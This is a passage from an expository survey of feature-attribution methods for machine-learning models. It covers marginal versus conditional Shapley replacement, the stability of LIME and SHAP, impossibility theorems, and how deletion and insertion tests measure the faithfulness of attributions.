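Conditional averages are hard to compute because few datasets contain many rows that match on fifteen features at once, for example. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) offers two solutions. One is to train a generative model to sample the missing values. The other is to train a second model to predict the original model's output from partly hidden inputs. If the training penalises squared errors, the best possible predictor is the conditional average, so no sampling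 is needed. TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees, has an option that averages over branches, weighting each by the number of training rows that went down it. This is meant to approximate the conditional average, but in a test by Frye and colleagues the scores were closer to those of marginal replacement.

Developers can also hide random features during training, so that the model learns to treat zero as "missing", or they can train a new model without the feature. Both approaches avoid giving a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. But retraining shows what a model could learn from the remaining data. If a bank's model has already rejected an applicant, a new model trained without income data is weak evidence about why the old one rejected her.

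### Two coins that always agree

A small example shows how far the rules can diverge. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be fair coins that always agree, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever occur, and let the input be (1, 1). The model is *f* = *x*₁, which ignores the second coin. A second model is:

*g* = *x*₁ + 10*x*₂(1 − *x*₁)

The extra term is zero unless *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, which never happens in real data. So *f* and *g* give the same output on every real input.

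| Features kept | *f*, marginal | *g*, marginal | *f* or *g*, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1/2 | 11/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **1/2 and 0** | **−2 and 5/2** | **1/4 and 1/4** |

The rules disagree only when the second coin is the only one kept. Conditional replacement then sets the first coin to 1 to match it, so the output is 1. Either coin alone is therefore enough to produce a 1, as in OR, so the two share the credit equally and each gets 1/4, even though *f* never reads the second coin.

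When only the second coin is kept, marginal replacement draws the first coin again at random. For *f*, the output then averages 1/2, the same as with neither coin kept, so the second coin scores zero. For *g*, half the draws produce the impossible input (0, 1), where the output is 10, so the average is 11/2. The first coin's Shapley value is ½ × (1 − 1/2) + ½ × (1 − 11/2) = −2, and the second's is ½ × (11/2 − 1/2) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 5/2. A reader would conclude that the first coin lowered the output, although the output of *g* equals the first coin on every real input.

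Even the details of marginal replacement change the Shapley values. For the table, both missing coins were drawn from the same row, so they agree when neither is kept. If the investigator draws each coin separately, *g* averages 3 when neither is kept, and the Shapley values become −3.25 and 1.25. If missing coins are always replaced with zero, the values are −4 and 5.

### The case for marginal replacement

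The example of *f* comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, who argue for marginal replacement. They start from the premise that an explanation of a model concerns only the model. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the model, which affect only its output. A person's age may affect their income, but the number entered for age does not affect the number entered for income.

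If so, how much an entry matters is a causal question, which we can answer by intervening: we set the entry to a value and leave the rest alone. Typing 1 into the first field tells us nothing about the second coin, although observing that the first coin shows 1 would tell us that the second does too. Intervening therefore amounts to marginal replacement, in which the other entries keep their overall distribution, including any relations among themselves.

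Janzing and colleagues conclude that the second coin's score of 1/4 shows that conditional replacement is a mistake. The score is consistent with the rule that a feature that contributes nothing gets a Shapley value of zero, because the rule is about coalition values, and under conditional replacement the second coin raises the coalition value from 1/2 to 1. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones in KernelSHAP as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity, and that bringing them closer to the conditional averages makes them worse.

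Under this argument, the strange scores for *g* are also acceptable. If somebody typed in (0, 1), *g* would output 10 and *f* would output 0, so they are different functions and an explanation of the function should reflect that. This is a strength only if someone needs to know what the model does with an input that never occurs. A security tester might, because an attacker can enter anything, but a doctor who wants to understand one patient's prediction probably doesn't.

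*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps the idea of intervening on features but argues that the relations between them in the outside world matter. Marginal replacement captures only direct effects. Suppose a model predicts illness from lung capacity and ignores smoking history. Smoking gets a score of zero, although it may be the reason the patient's lung capacity is low. In the paper's method, intervening on one feature can also change the features it affects in the world, so smoking can receive credit. This requires the investigator to know which features cause which.

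### The case against impossible inputs

Frye and colleagues object to any use of impossible inputs. Training does not constrain a model's outputs on these inputs, so those outputs may be arbitrary. They show that *g* is one of many models with this problem. Whenever features are related, some expression of them equals zero on all real data, and adding it to a model changes the marginal scores without changing any prediction on real data.

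They tested this on census data with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained the network further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but under marginal replacement its score for sex was zero. Under conditional replacement, the two networks had similar scores for sex. An auditor who relied on marginal scores could conclude that the penalty had removed the dependence on sex, even though nearly all the decisions were unchanged.

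Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under conditional replacement, the coalition values of two models differ by at most the largest difference between the models' outputs on realistic inputs. Under constant or marginal replacement, the bound is the largest difference on any input. For *f* and *g*, these bounds are 0 and 10, respectively.

Frye and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 data points, each with 20 features that were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The researchers trained models that identified the outliers with perfect accuracy, and counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five highest scores. Marginal replacement failed in a quarter of cases when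 there was little noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which creates new outliers that the model reacts to. The comparison somewhat favors conditional replacement, because the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data and didn't have to estimate it.

Hooker and Mentch found similar errors in permutation tests, which shuffle one column of a table and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. They simulated an outcome that depends on ten features in known proportions. Five of the features had equal effects, and two of those five were strongly correlated. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks both gave the correlated pair higher importance than the other three, and often ranked the pair above a feature whose true effect was 20%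 larger. Linear models ranked all the features correctly.

To find out why, Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on an outcome that depended only on *x*₁, with a correlated feature *x*₂ that had no effect. The real data lay along a diagonal, with both features low or both high, but shuffling scattered the points over the whole square. In the corners without real data, each tree used a prediction from one end of the diagonal or the other, so the output varied with *x*₂ as well. Neural networks' predictions in those corners differed widely from one training run to the next. Shuffling gives the right answer when applied to the true function, so Hooker and Mentch attribute the error to extrapolation, meaning the model's predictions in regions without data. The error occurs only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible.

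Someone who agrees with Janzing and colleagues could reply that the score is accurate about the forest, because the forest does respond to *x*₂ in those corners. But the score misrepresents how the features relate to the outcome, which is what most users of permutation tests want to know.

Hooker and Mentch tried four alternatives, including conditional replacement and several forms of retraining, and all four ranked the features in nearly the same order. But the choice can matter. In data on bicycle rentals, temperature looked important in an ordinary permutation test but quite unimportant when the researchers retrained the model after shuffling the temperatures.

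The alternatives also lower the importance of correlated features, because each can stand in for the other. For a linear model, conditional replacement scales a feature's importance by the share of its variance that the other features can't predict. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, that share is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so each keeps 19% of the importance it would have under shuffling.

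*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also rejects ordinary shuffling and proposes three alternatives. The first measures importance with conditional replacement. The second uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve the correlations but carry no extra information about the outcome. The third restricts plots of a feature's effect to values near the real data. In the paper's theoretical and numerical results, these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

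### Objections to both rules

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. They share the objection to impossible inputs. Suppose the third column of a table is the product of the first two. Replacing a value in that column with a draw from its marginal distribution will almost always make the product wrong, and the model's output for that row has little to do with the prediction being explained.

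Conditional replacement avoids this, but its scores depend on which columns the investigator lists. For AND with two independent fair coins, *A* and *B*, both showing 1, each coin has a Shapley value of 3/8. Adding a column *C* that is an exact copy of *B* leaves the predictions unchanged, but the score of *A* rises to 5/12, while *B* and *C* get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. *A* gains because it now comes after at least one of *B* and *C* in two thirds of the orders, whereas it came after *B* in only half. If *B* is a sensitive attribute and *C* is a harmless-looking copy, two auditors who list different columns will report different amounts of influence for the same model.

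Kumar and colleagues also discuss a proposed fix, which counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the coin example, the scores for *f* become 1/2 and 0 if the first coin determines the second, but 0 and 1/2 if the second determines the first. In the latter case, all the credit goes to a coin that the model doesn't use. The scores also depend on causal knowledge that the investigator may lack, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

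Exact conditional Shapley values are also difficult to obtain in practice. They require a distribution for every subset of features, and estimating these distributions requires a model of the data, which may have errors. Conditional scores can also be less stable. Lin and colleagues show that when some features almost determine others, a small change in the kept values can greatly change the likely values of the missing ones. In that case, their guarantee that similar inputs will have similar coalition values is weaker for the conditional rule than for the other two.

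*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a middle position, which is to intervene on features but stay within the range of realistic data. This rules out inputs such as (0, 1), but it doesn't settle the dispute about the coins. If the second coin is 1 and only realistic pairs are allowed, the first must also be 1, so the attribution for *f* is again 1/4 for each coin.

### Choosing by purpose

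*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither rule is right in general. Marginal replacement is true to the model because features the model doesn't use always score zero, while conditional replacement is true to the data because it credits any feature that carries relevant information.

A linear model shows the difference between marginal and conditional Shapley values. A feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, β(*x* − μ). Chen and colleagues use the model *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃, where every feature has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a current value of 1. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.9, their conditional values are 2.45 and 2.55, which are nearly equal even though the coefficients are 2 and 3.

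Chen and colleagues illustrate being true to the model with an applicant whose loan a bank has rejected and who wants to know what to change. The researchers trained a model on loan records to predict the risk of default, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional scores, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. The set-up partly guarantees this result, because in the kind of model they used, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds of default by exactly β(*x* − μ), the marginal score. Real applicants also cannot always change one feature while the others stay fixed. Still, the experiment shows that conditional scores can direct an applicant to features that the model ignores.

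An experiment on being true to the data used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model was a Lasso, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and little or none to the rest. A biologist choosing genes to test in the laboratory doesn't want to miss a cause because the Lasso gave the weight to a correlated gene instead. However many top-ranked genes were counted, ranking by conditional scores found more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores. Using a version of the Lasso that spreads weight over correlated features also helped, because the marginal scores then spread the credit too.

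Audits for discrimination can call for either conditional or marginal replacement. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Conditional replacement gave credit to body mass index, although it was not an input, because it correlates with features that were. The same calculation can reveal that a lender's model has reconstructed race from postcodes. Checking whether race itself was an input requires marginal replacement or the list of input columns.

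Frye and colleagues favour conditional replacement, but their results support the division by purpose. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, and trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The original forest's conditional scores matched the scores computed from the retrained forests. Conditional scores for an accurate model therefore show which features predict the outcome, and so reveal less about how that model differs from other accurate models.

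### What to report

"The Shapley value" of a feature is ambiguous unless the writer names the replacement rule, since the second coin's value could be 0 or 1/4. In the checklist in their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state what a missing feature means, which constant or dataset the replacements come from, and how many samples they drew. They don't consider it a flaw that scores change with the replacement, provided that researchers name it and don't present the result as the only possible one. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both used the same output, features and replacement rule.

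For tables, Sarpong and Commey suggest marginal replacement as the default, with a discussion of conditional scores when columns are related by construction. This conflicts with Borgonovo and colleagues' advice that year to avoid unrestricted shuffling, so there is still no agreed default for correlated data. The first paper mainly concerns single predictions, and the second a feature's overall importance.

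Reporting both marginal and conditional scores takes more computation, but comparing them is informative. If a feature has a marginal score of zero but a clearly positive conditional score, like the second coin under *f*, the conditional score probably comes from a correlated feature. Large marginal scores of opposite sign on two correlated features, like −2 and 5/2 under *g*, are a reason to check what the model does with combinations of values that never occur.

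## When the scores mislead about a classifier

Readers can draw false conclusions from the scores even when the investigator has chosen a suitable replacement rule, stated it and computed every score correctly. Nearly identical inputs do not always have nearly identical scores, and a positive score does not always mean that increasing the feature would increase the output.

### Scores that change when the input barely does

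*S-LIME* (2021) tests how much LIME's random sampling affects its scores. The classifier was a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. LIME explained the same prediction 100 times, drawing 1,000 samples and choosing five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. Someone who ran LIME once would have seen five features and no sign that another run might replace two of them.

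The Lasso makes this worse by raising the chance of selecting a spurious feature. Drawing more samples helps, and *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports that LIME's stability on text classifiers also depends heavily on the number of samples. It's hard to know in advance how many are enough, so the practical check is to run LIME several times and compare the lists of features it selects.

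Exact scores can also change abruptly from one input to the next. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this with a ratio, where φ(*x*) is the list of scores for input *x*:

*L*(*x*) = largest value of ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖ over inputs *x*′ close to *x*

LIME and SHAP gave stable scores for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network their scores differed considerably between neighbouring points. Adding noise to an image of a handwritten digit barely changed the probability of the predicted digit, but in some cases it dramatically changed the scores from LIME and occlusion. Perturbation methods were generally less stable than gradient methods, but gradient methods were also unstable. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the class probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different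 saliency map.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola object to their own test on the grounds that the model itself may be unstable, relying on background noise in one image and not in the next. Someone debugging the model would want the scores to include that noise, while someone using it to study the world would want them to concentrate on features the model uses consistently.

Lin and colleagues show how the stability of the scores depends on the model. If the model's output never changes by more than *L* times the distance between two inputs, the same limit applies to every coalition value under constant or marginal replacement. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two coalition values, so it can change by at most 2*L* times the distance. For *d* features, the full list of scores can therefore change by at most 2√*d* × *L* times the distance. Occlusion has the same bound, and RISE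 has half that bound.

For conditional replacement, *L* becomes *L* + 2*BM*, where *B* is the largest size of the output and *M* measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features shift as the kept ones change. *M* is zero if the features are independent. For two normally distributed features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, Lin and colleagues' formula gives an *M* of about 1.5. For a classifier that outputs a probability, the constant is then about *L* + 3, and it rises to about *L* + 10 at a correlation of 0.99.

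These bounds mean that a smoother model has more stable scores, which Lin and colleagues also found in experiments. The bounds guarantee little for a network with a very large *L*. LIME's stability also depends on the width of the region it samples from. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for a continuous version of LIME, the constant is the model's largest gradient divided by twice the standard deviation of the samples. Wider sampling makes the scores more stable but less specific to the model's behavior near the input.

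A model's instability can also distort the tests. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, and the model misclassified about half of the noisy versions. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. If the output changes that much, the scores should change too. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare an image only with others that are close to it and have nearly the same logit for the predicted class. They train a generative network to produce such images and measure the average distance between the attributions.

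This is a fairer test, but it doesn't explain the earlier findings, since the probabilities in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's examples hardly changed. Equal outputs also don't guarantee that a model is using the same features. For example, a model that outputs the larger of two features gives 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Both gradients are correct. Shapley values with zero as the replacement change much less, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). An abrupt change in the scores is therefore a reason to examine the model between the two inputs, but it doesn't prove that the method is faulty.

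Retraining a model can change the scores too. When two features carry the same information, one model may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate model mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The proof has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. Any single order is wrong for one of the two models, so a ranking must either leave the features tied or change with the model. The order of two highly correlated features in a SHAP chart may therefore reflect which model the developer happened to train.

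### From a score to what the model would do

People often read an attribution as a prediction of what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, in thousands of dollars, to compute an approval score. An applicant earns 50, and the investigator replaces a missing income with 20. Here are three possible models:

| Income | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
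| Falling model | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Flat model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In all three models, the attribution for income is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. But if the applicant starts earning 60, the approval score goes up in the rising model, goes down in the falling model and stays the same in the flat model.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline, which may be a dataset or a single reference input. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along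 a path from the baseline to the input.

The theorem concerns how the output depends on one feature, *x*ⱼ, within a distance δ of its current value. It has two further conditions:

- The feature's range must extend beyond this interval on both sides, and the baseline must have some probability in that part of the range outside the interval.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough. For each behaviour in question, it must include every model that follows that behaviour inside the interval, whatever the other features are, and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

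Now choose any two behaviours inside the interval, such as rising and falling. A reader sees only the attribution and decides which behaviour the model has, possibly with the help of a coin toss. Let the specificity be the reader's lowest probability of being right about any model with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest probability for the second. Then, whatever rule the reader follows:

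specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives a total of exactly 1, so no reader can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof generalises the bank example. If a model depends only on *x*ⱼ, then by linearity and completeness the score of *x*ⱼ is the current output minus the average output over the baseline, and every other feature scores zero. We can fix the model's behaviour inside the interval and raise or lower its output outside to give the baseline average, and so the score, any value we choose. A model that rises inside the interval and one that falls there can therefore have identical attributions. A reader who sees that attribution and answers "falling" with probability *p* is right about the falling model with probability *p* and about the rising one with probability 1 − *p*.

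This undermines two common uses of attributions. One is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that a model should ignore. The model may still rely on a watermark that scores zero, and small changes to one with a large score may not matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer drug trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival results. The other is recourse, or advice on how to change a decision. The applicant can't tell from a positive score for income whether earning more would help.

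There is also a risk of deliberate deception, since a developer can build a model so that its explanations look innocuous.

The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that attributions also mislead on the models people actually train. They prove that for a very simple family of polynomials, with one coefficient drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. To get the true answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. The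 image tests scored single pixels, so they provide little evidence about larger regions.

SHAP was never meant to describe small changes. The score of 0.3 is an accurate comparison between an income of 50 and an income of 20, but it can't support advice about a different change. Marginal scores worked in Chen and colleagues' loan experiment because the researchers made exactly the change that the scores measure.

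Some inferences remain sound. In a linear model, a change has the same effect everywhere, so attributions can recover it. In any smooth model, the gradient reliably indicates the effect of a sufficiently small change. Complete and linear methods can fail even for such small changes because they still depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion, which isn't complete, but this doesn't guarantee that occlusion works.

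The most reliable option is often to ask the model directly. The bank can enter an income of 60 and read the new approval score. For a less specific question, such as whether any change of up to δ in a feature can move the output by at least ε, Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries *n* random values. If the output can't change faster than *L* times the change in the feature, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

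1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))^*n*

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries required grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and ten features require about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. Before running such a test, the investigator has to decide which features may change, how far they may change, and how large an effect matters.

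### Irrelevant features with high scores

We can also ask which features were enough to settle a decision. Suppose a classifier takes four features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if *x*₄ is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1). Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use this example in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* to argue that Shapley values can be badly misleading.

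They call a set of features sufficient if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the example, keeping the first three features at 1 guarantees an output of 0. No set that leaves out one of them is sufficient, because changing that feature to 0 while *x*₄ is 1 makes the output 1. The first three features are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and *x*₄ is irrelevant.

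To compute the Shapley values, replace each missing feature with 0 or 1 at equal odds. The coalition value depends only on how many of the first three features are kept and whether *x*₄ is kept:

| Number of the first three features kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output without *x*₄ | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average output with *x*₄ | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gain from adding *x*₄ | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

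Each column has a weight of 1/4, so the Shapley value of *x*₄ is 11/64, or about 0.17. The four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, so the first three total −23/64, or about −0.12 each. The irrelevant feature, *x*₄, therefore has the largest score in absolute terms.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for every number of features from four up. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four Boolean features. About 62% of the functions had at least one input for which an irrelevant feature had a larger score than a relevant one. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 1,664 of the more than a million combinations of function and input. These counts give every function equal weight, so they don't measure how often the problem arises in trained models.

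Marques-Silva and Huang argue that *x*₄ should have a score of zero, because it plays no part in keeping the prediction at 0 or in changing it. This is their reply to a possible defence of Shapley values, which is that the positive score of *x*₄ counts towards an output of 1, while the negative scores of the other features explain the actual output of 0.

Their reply is right about sufficiency, but *x*₄ affects how fragile the decision is. When *x*₄ is 1, changing any one of the other features changes the output, whereas no change to them can do so once *x*₄ is 0. If nothing else is known, learning that *x*₄ is 1 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value accurately summarizes such changes in the expected output, but it doesn't show that *x*₄ was needed for the decision.

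These scores are exact, but the SHAP software usually estimates them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by Huang and Marques-Silva, compared the software's feature rankings with exact ones for 3,200 predictions by small decision trees. The rankings matched completely in only 113 cases.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value given to each coalition, the set of features held fixed. In one version, this value is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the other features vary. In a stricter version, it is 1 if the fixed features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise.

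They illustrate the original problem with an even smaller model, which has two features. It outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first is 0, it outputs −1/2 if the second is 0 and 3/2 if the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone determines the output, yet its ordinary Shapley value is 0 and the second feature's is 1/4. Keeping the first feature raises the average output by 1/4 when the second is not kept and lowers it by 1/4 when the second is kept, so the two effects cancel.

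| Coalition value | Two-feature model | Four-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 and 1/4 | −0.12 for each of the first three, 0.17 for *x*₄ |
| Probability of the same output | 1/2 and 0 | 0.12 for each of the first three, −0.17 for *x*₄ |
| Whether the output is guaranteed | 1 and 0 | 1/3 for each of the first three, 0 for *x*₄ |

Computing the scores from the probability that the output stays the same corrects them for the two-feature model. For the four-feature classifier, it only reverses their signs, because that classifier's output is already 0 or 1. This version is still easy to use with existing software. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs. The ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the modified software never did.

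Under the stricter version, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. A follow-up, *The Explanation Game* (2025), likewise attributes the misleading scores solely to the choice of coalition value, and implements the new scores. However, computing them is NP-hard even for some types of circuit whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute. The guarantee also has to hold for every combination of feature values, including those that never occur in real data, and a single exception counts as much as a thousand. The ordinary scores may therefore be more useful to someone who wants to know what typically affects a prediction.

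### Responses of the same size with different meanings

The cancellation in the two-feature model happened because the Shapley value averages responses with opposite signs. Averaging their absolute sizes would avoid the cancellation but would hide whether the feature raised or lowered the output. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026), short for "decomposition of evidence, contradiction and fragility", instead separates the responses, using the effect on the complete input as the reference.

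DECAF starts with two versions of an input that differ in one factor, such as a photograph with its original background and with a different one. It reveals both gradually from a common starting point that carries no information. At each stage *t*, it records *r*(*t*), the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions. The last difference, *d*, is the effect of the factor when both versions are fully visible.

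If *d* is at least as large as a chosen threshold ε, stages where *r*(*t*) has the same sign as *d* count as evidence, and stages where it has the opposite sign count as contradiction. If *d* is smaller than the threshold, every response counts as fragility. For each type, DECAF averages the sizes of the responses over all stages. In this invented example with three stages and a threshold of 0.05, the average size is 0.20 in every row:

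| Differences at the three stages | Evidence | Contradiction | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

A user who saw only the average size would treat the three factors alike, even though the last has no effect on the complete input.

The paper proves that this is the only division of the responses that preserves their total size and follows the rules for the threshold and the signs. That result is modest, because the rules already contain most of the definition. The result for effects that depend on context is more useful. Suppose a factor normally changes the output by *m*. If the effect disappears in a quarter of contexts, evidence falls to 3*m*/4 and contradiction stays at zero. If the effect reverses in those contexts instead, evidence is still 3*m*/4, but contradiction rises to *m*/4.

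In experiments on synthetic images, the researcher trained 30 models on tasks where changing the context preserved, removed or reversed the effect of an object's colour. Contradiction correlated at 0.96 with how often the models' labels swapped, while the average size of the response had a correlation of about zero. Across 135 linear, tree-based and neural classifiers trained on a table of forest data, contradiction correlated at 0.99 with measured reversals, compared with −0.21 for SHAP.

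A larger test used 72 image classifiers and photographs in which only the background changed. It compared cases where the responses were almost equal in size but the models behaved differently in separate measurements. The largest DECAF component matched an observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for response size alone. Size scored low partly because the test selected cases with similar sizes. The comparison is good evidence that size leaves out information, but weaker evidence that DECAF would beat other detailed explanations.

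DECAF's scores depend on the two versions, how they are revealed and the threshold. Changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. Evidence barely changed while fragility more than quadrupled, so most of the extra response came from factors with little effect on the prediction for the complete images. The cause of a high fragility score isn't clear from the score alone, and could be unrealistic partial images or a prediction close to the boundary between two classes. A small change in a factor's final effect can also move it across the threshold, which switches its whole response between fragility and evidence or contradiction.

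## How attributions are tested, and what the tests can show

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to a person. It can have one property without the other. LIME's high scores for "Posting" and "Host" were implausible as evidence of atheism, but they were faithful because the classifier did rely on those words. An edge detector doesn't run the classifier, but its outline of the objects in a photograph can look much like a saliency map.

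Some researchers compare saliency maps with boxes people have drawn around the object. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, object that a model may not use the same features as a person, so these comparisons measure plausibility. Proving that a method satisfies axioms isn't enough either. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, note that giving every pixel the same score satisfies several proposed axioms but explains nothing. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experiment, and most of these experiments involve further perturbation.

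### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each removal. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. If *T*ₖ is the set of the *k* highest-scoring features and *D* is the full set, the results are:

deletion = average over *k* of *v*(*D* without *T*ₖ)

insertion = average over *k* of *v*(*T*ₖ)

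A faithful attribution should score low on the deletion test and high on the insertion test. Suppose a model computes 0.6*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃, the input is (1, 1, 1), and removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Order of features | Outputs during deletion | Deletion | Outputs during insertion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, third | 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.17 | 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 0.83 |
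| Third, second, first | 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.4, 1 | 0.50 |

Both tests favour the correct order, but they use only the order, so scores of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 would do as well as the correct 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

A test by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola uses the sizes of the scores. It removes one feature at a time and computes the correlation between the features' scores and the resulting drops in output. Occlusion uses these same drops as its scores. If the test and occlusion use the same replacement rule, occlusion therefore gets a correlation of 1 on any model, however misleading the replacement is.

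### Testing a method with its own replacement rule

Deletion tests have a milder form of this circularity. Suppose a model computes *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ and the input is (3, 2), so the output is 7. In the data, *x*₁ averages 0 and *x*₂ averages 1.5.

| Replacement | Output without the first feature | Output without the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

Occlusion with zeros ranks the second feature higher, while occlusion with averages ranks the first higher. Each ranking scores better than the other on the deletion test that uses its own replacement, and worse on the test that uses the other replacement. So if RISE, which blacks out pixels, does well on a test that also blacks out pixels, part of its success may come from that match. A fairer test would use a replacement that none of the methods being compared used.

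Gradient methods face a different disadvantage. A deletion test would count the gradient's ranking of the two investments as wrong, because the test measures the effect of removing a whole investment, while the gradient measures the effect of a small change.

### How consistent the results are

Tomsett and colleagues examined the tests using one network that classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy. They compared four attribution methods, including a version of SHAP that works backwards through the network, and added an edge detector as a control. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

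Which method scored best depended on what replaced the removed pixels. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the input scored best with average colours, and SHAP scored best with random ones. Removing the least relevant pixels first, which should change the output slowly, reversed the ranking. The edge detector was then among the best, although it doesn't use the network at all. It gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information that the network uses.

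Results also varied from image to image. To measure this, Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a judge ranking the methods and computed Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement between judges:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

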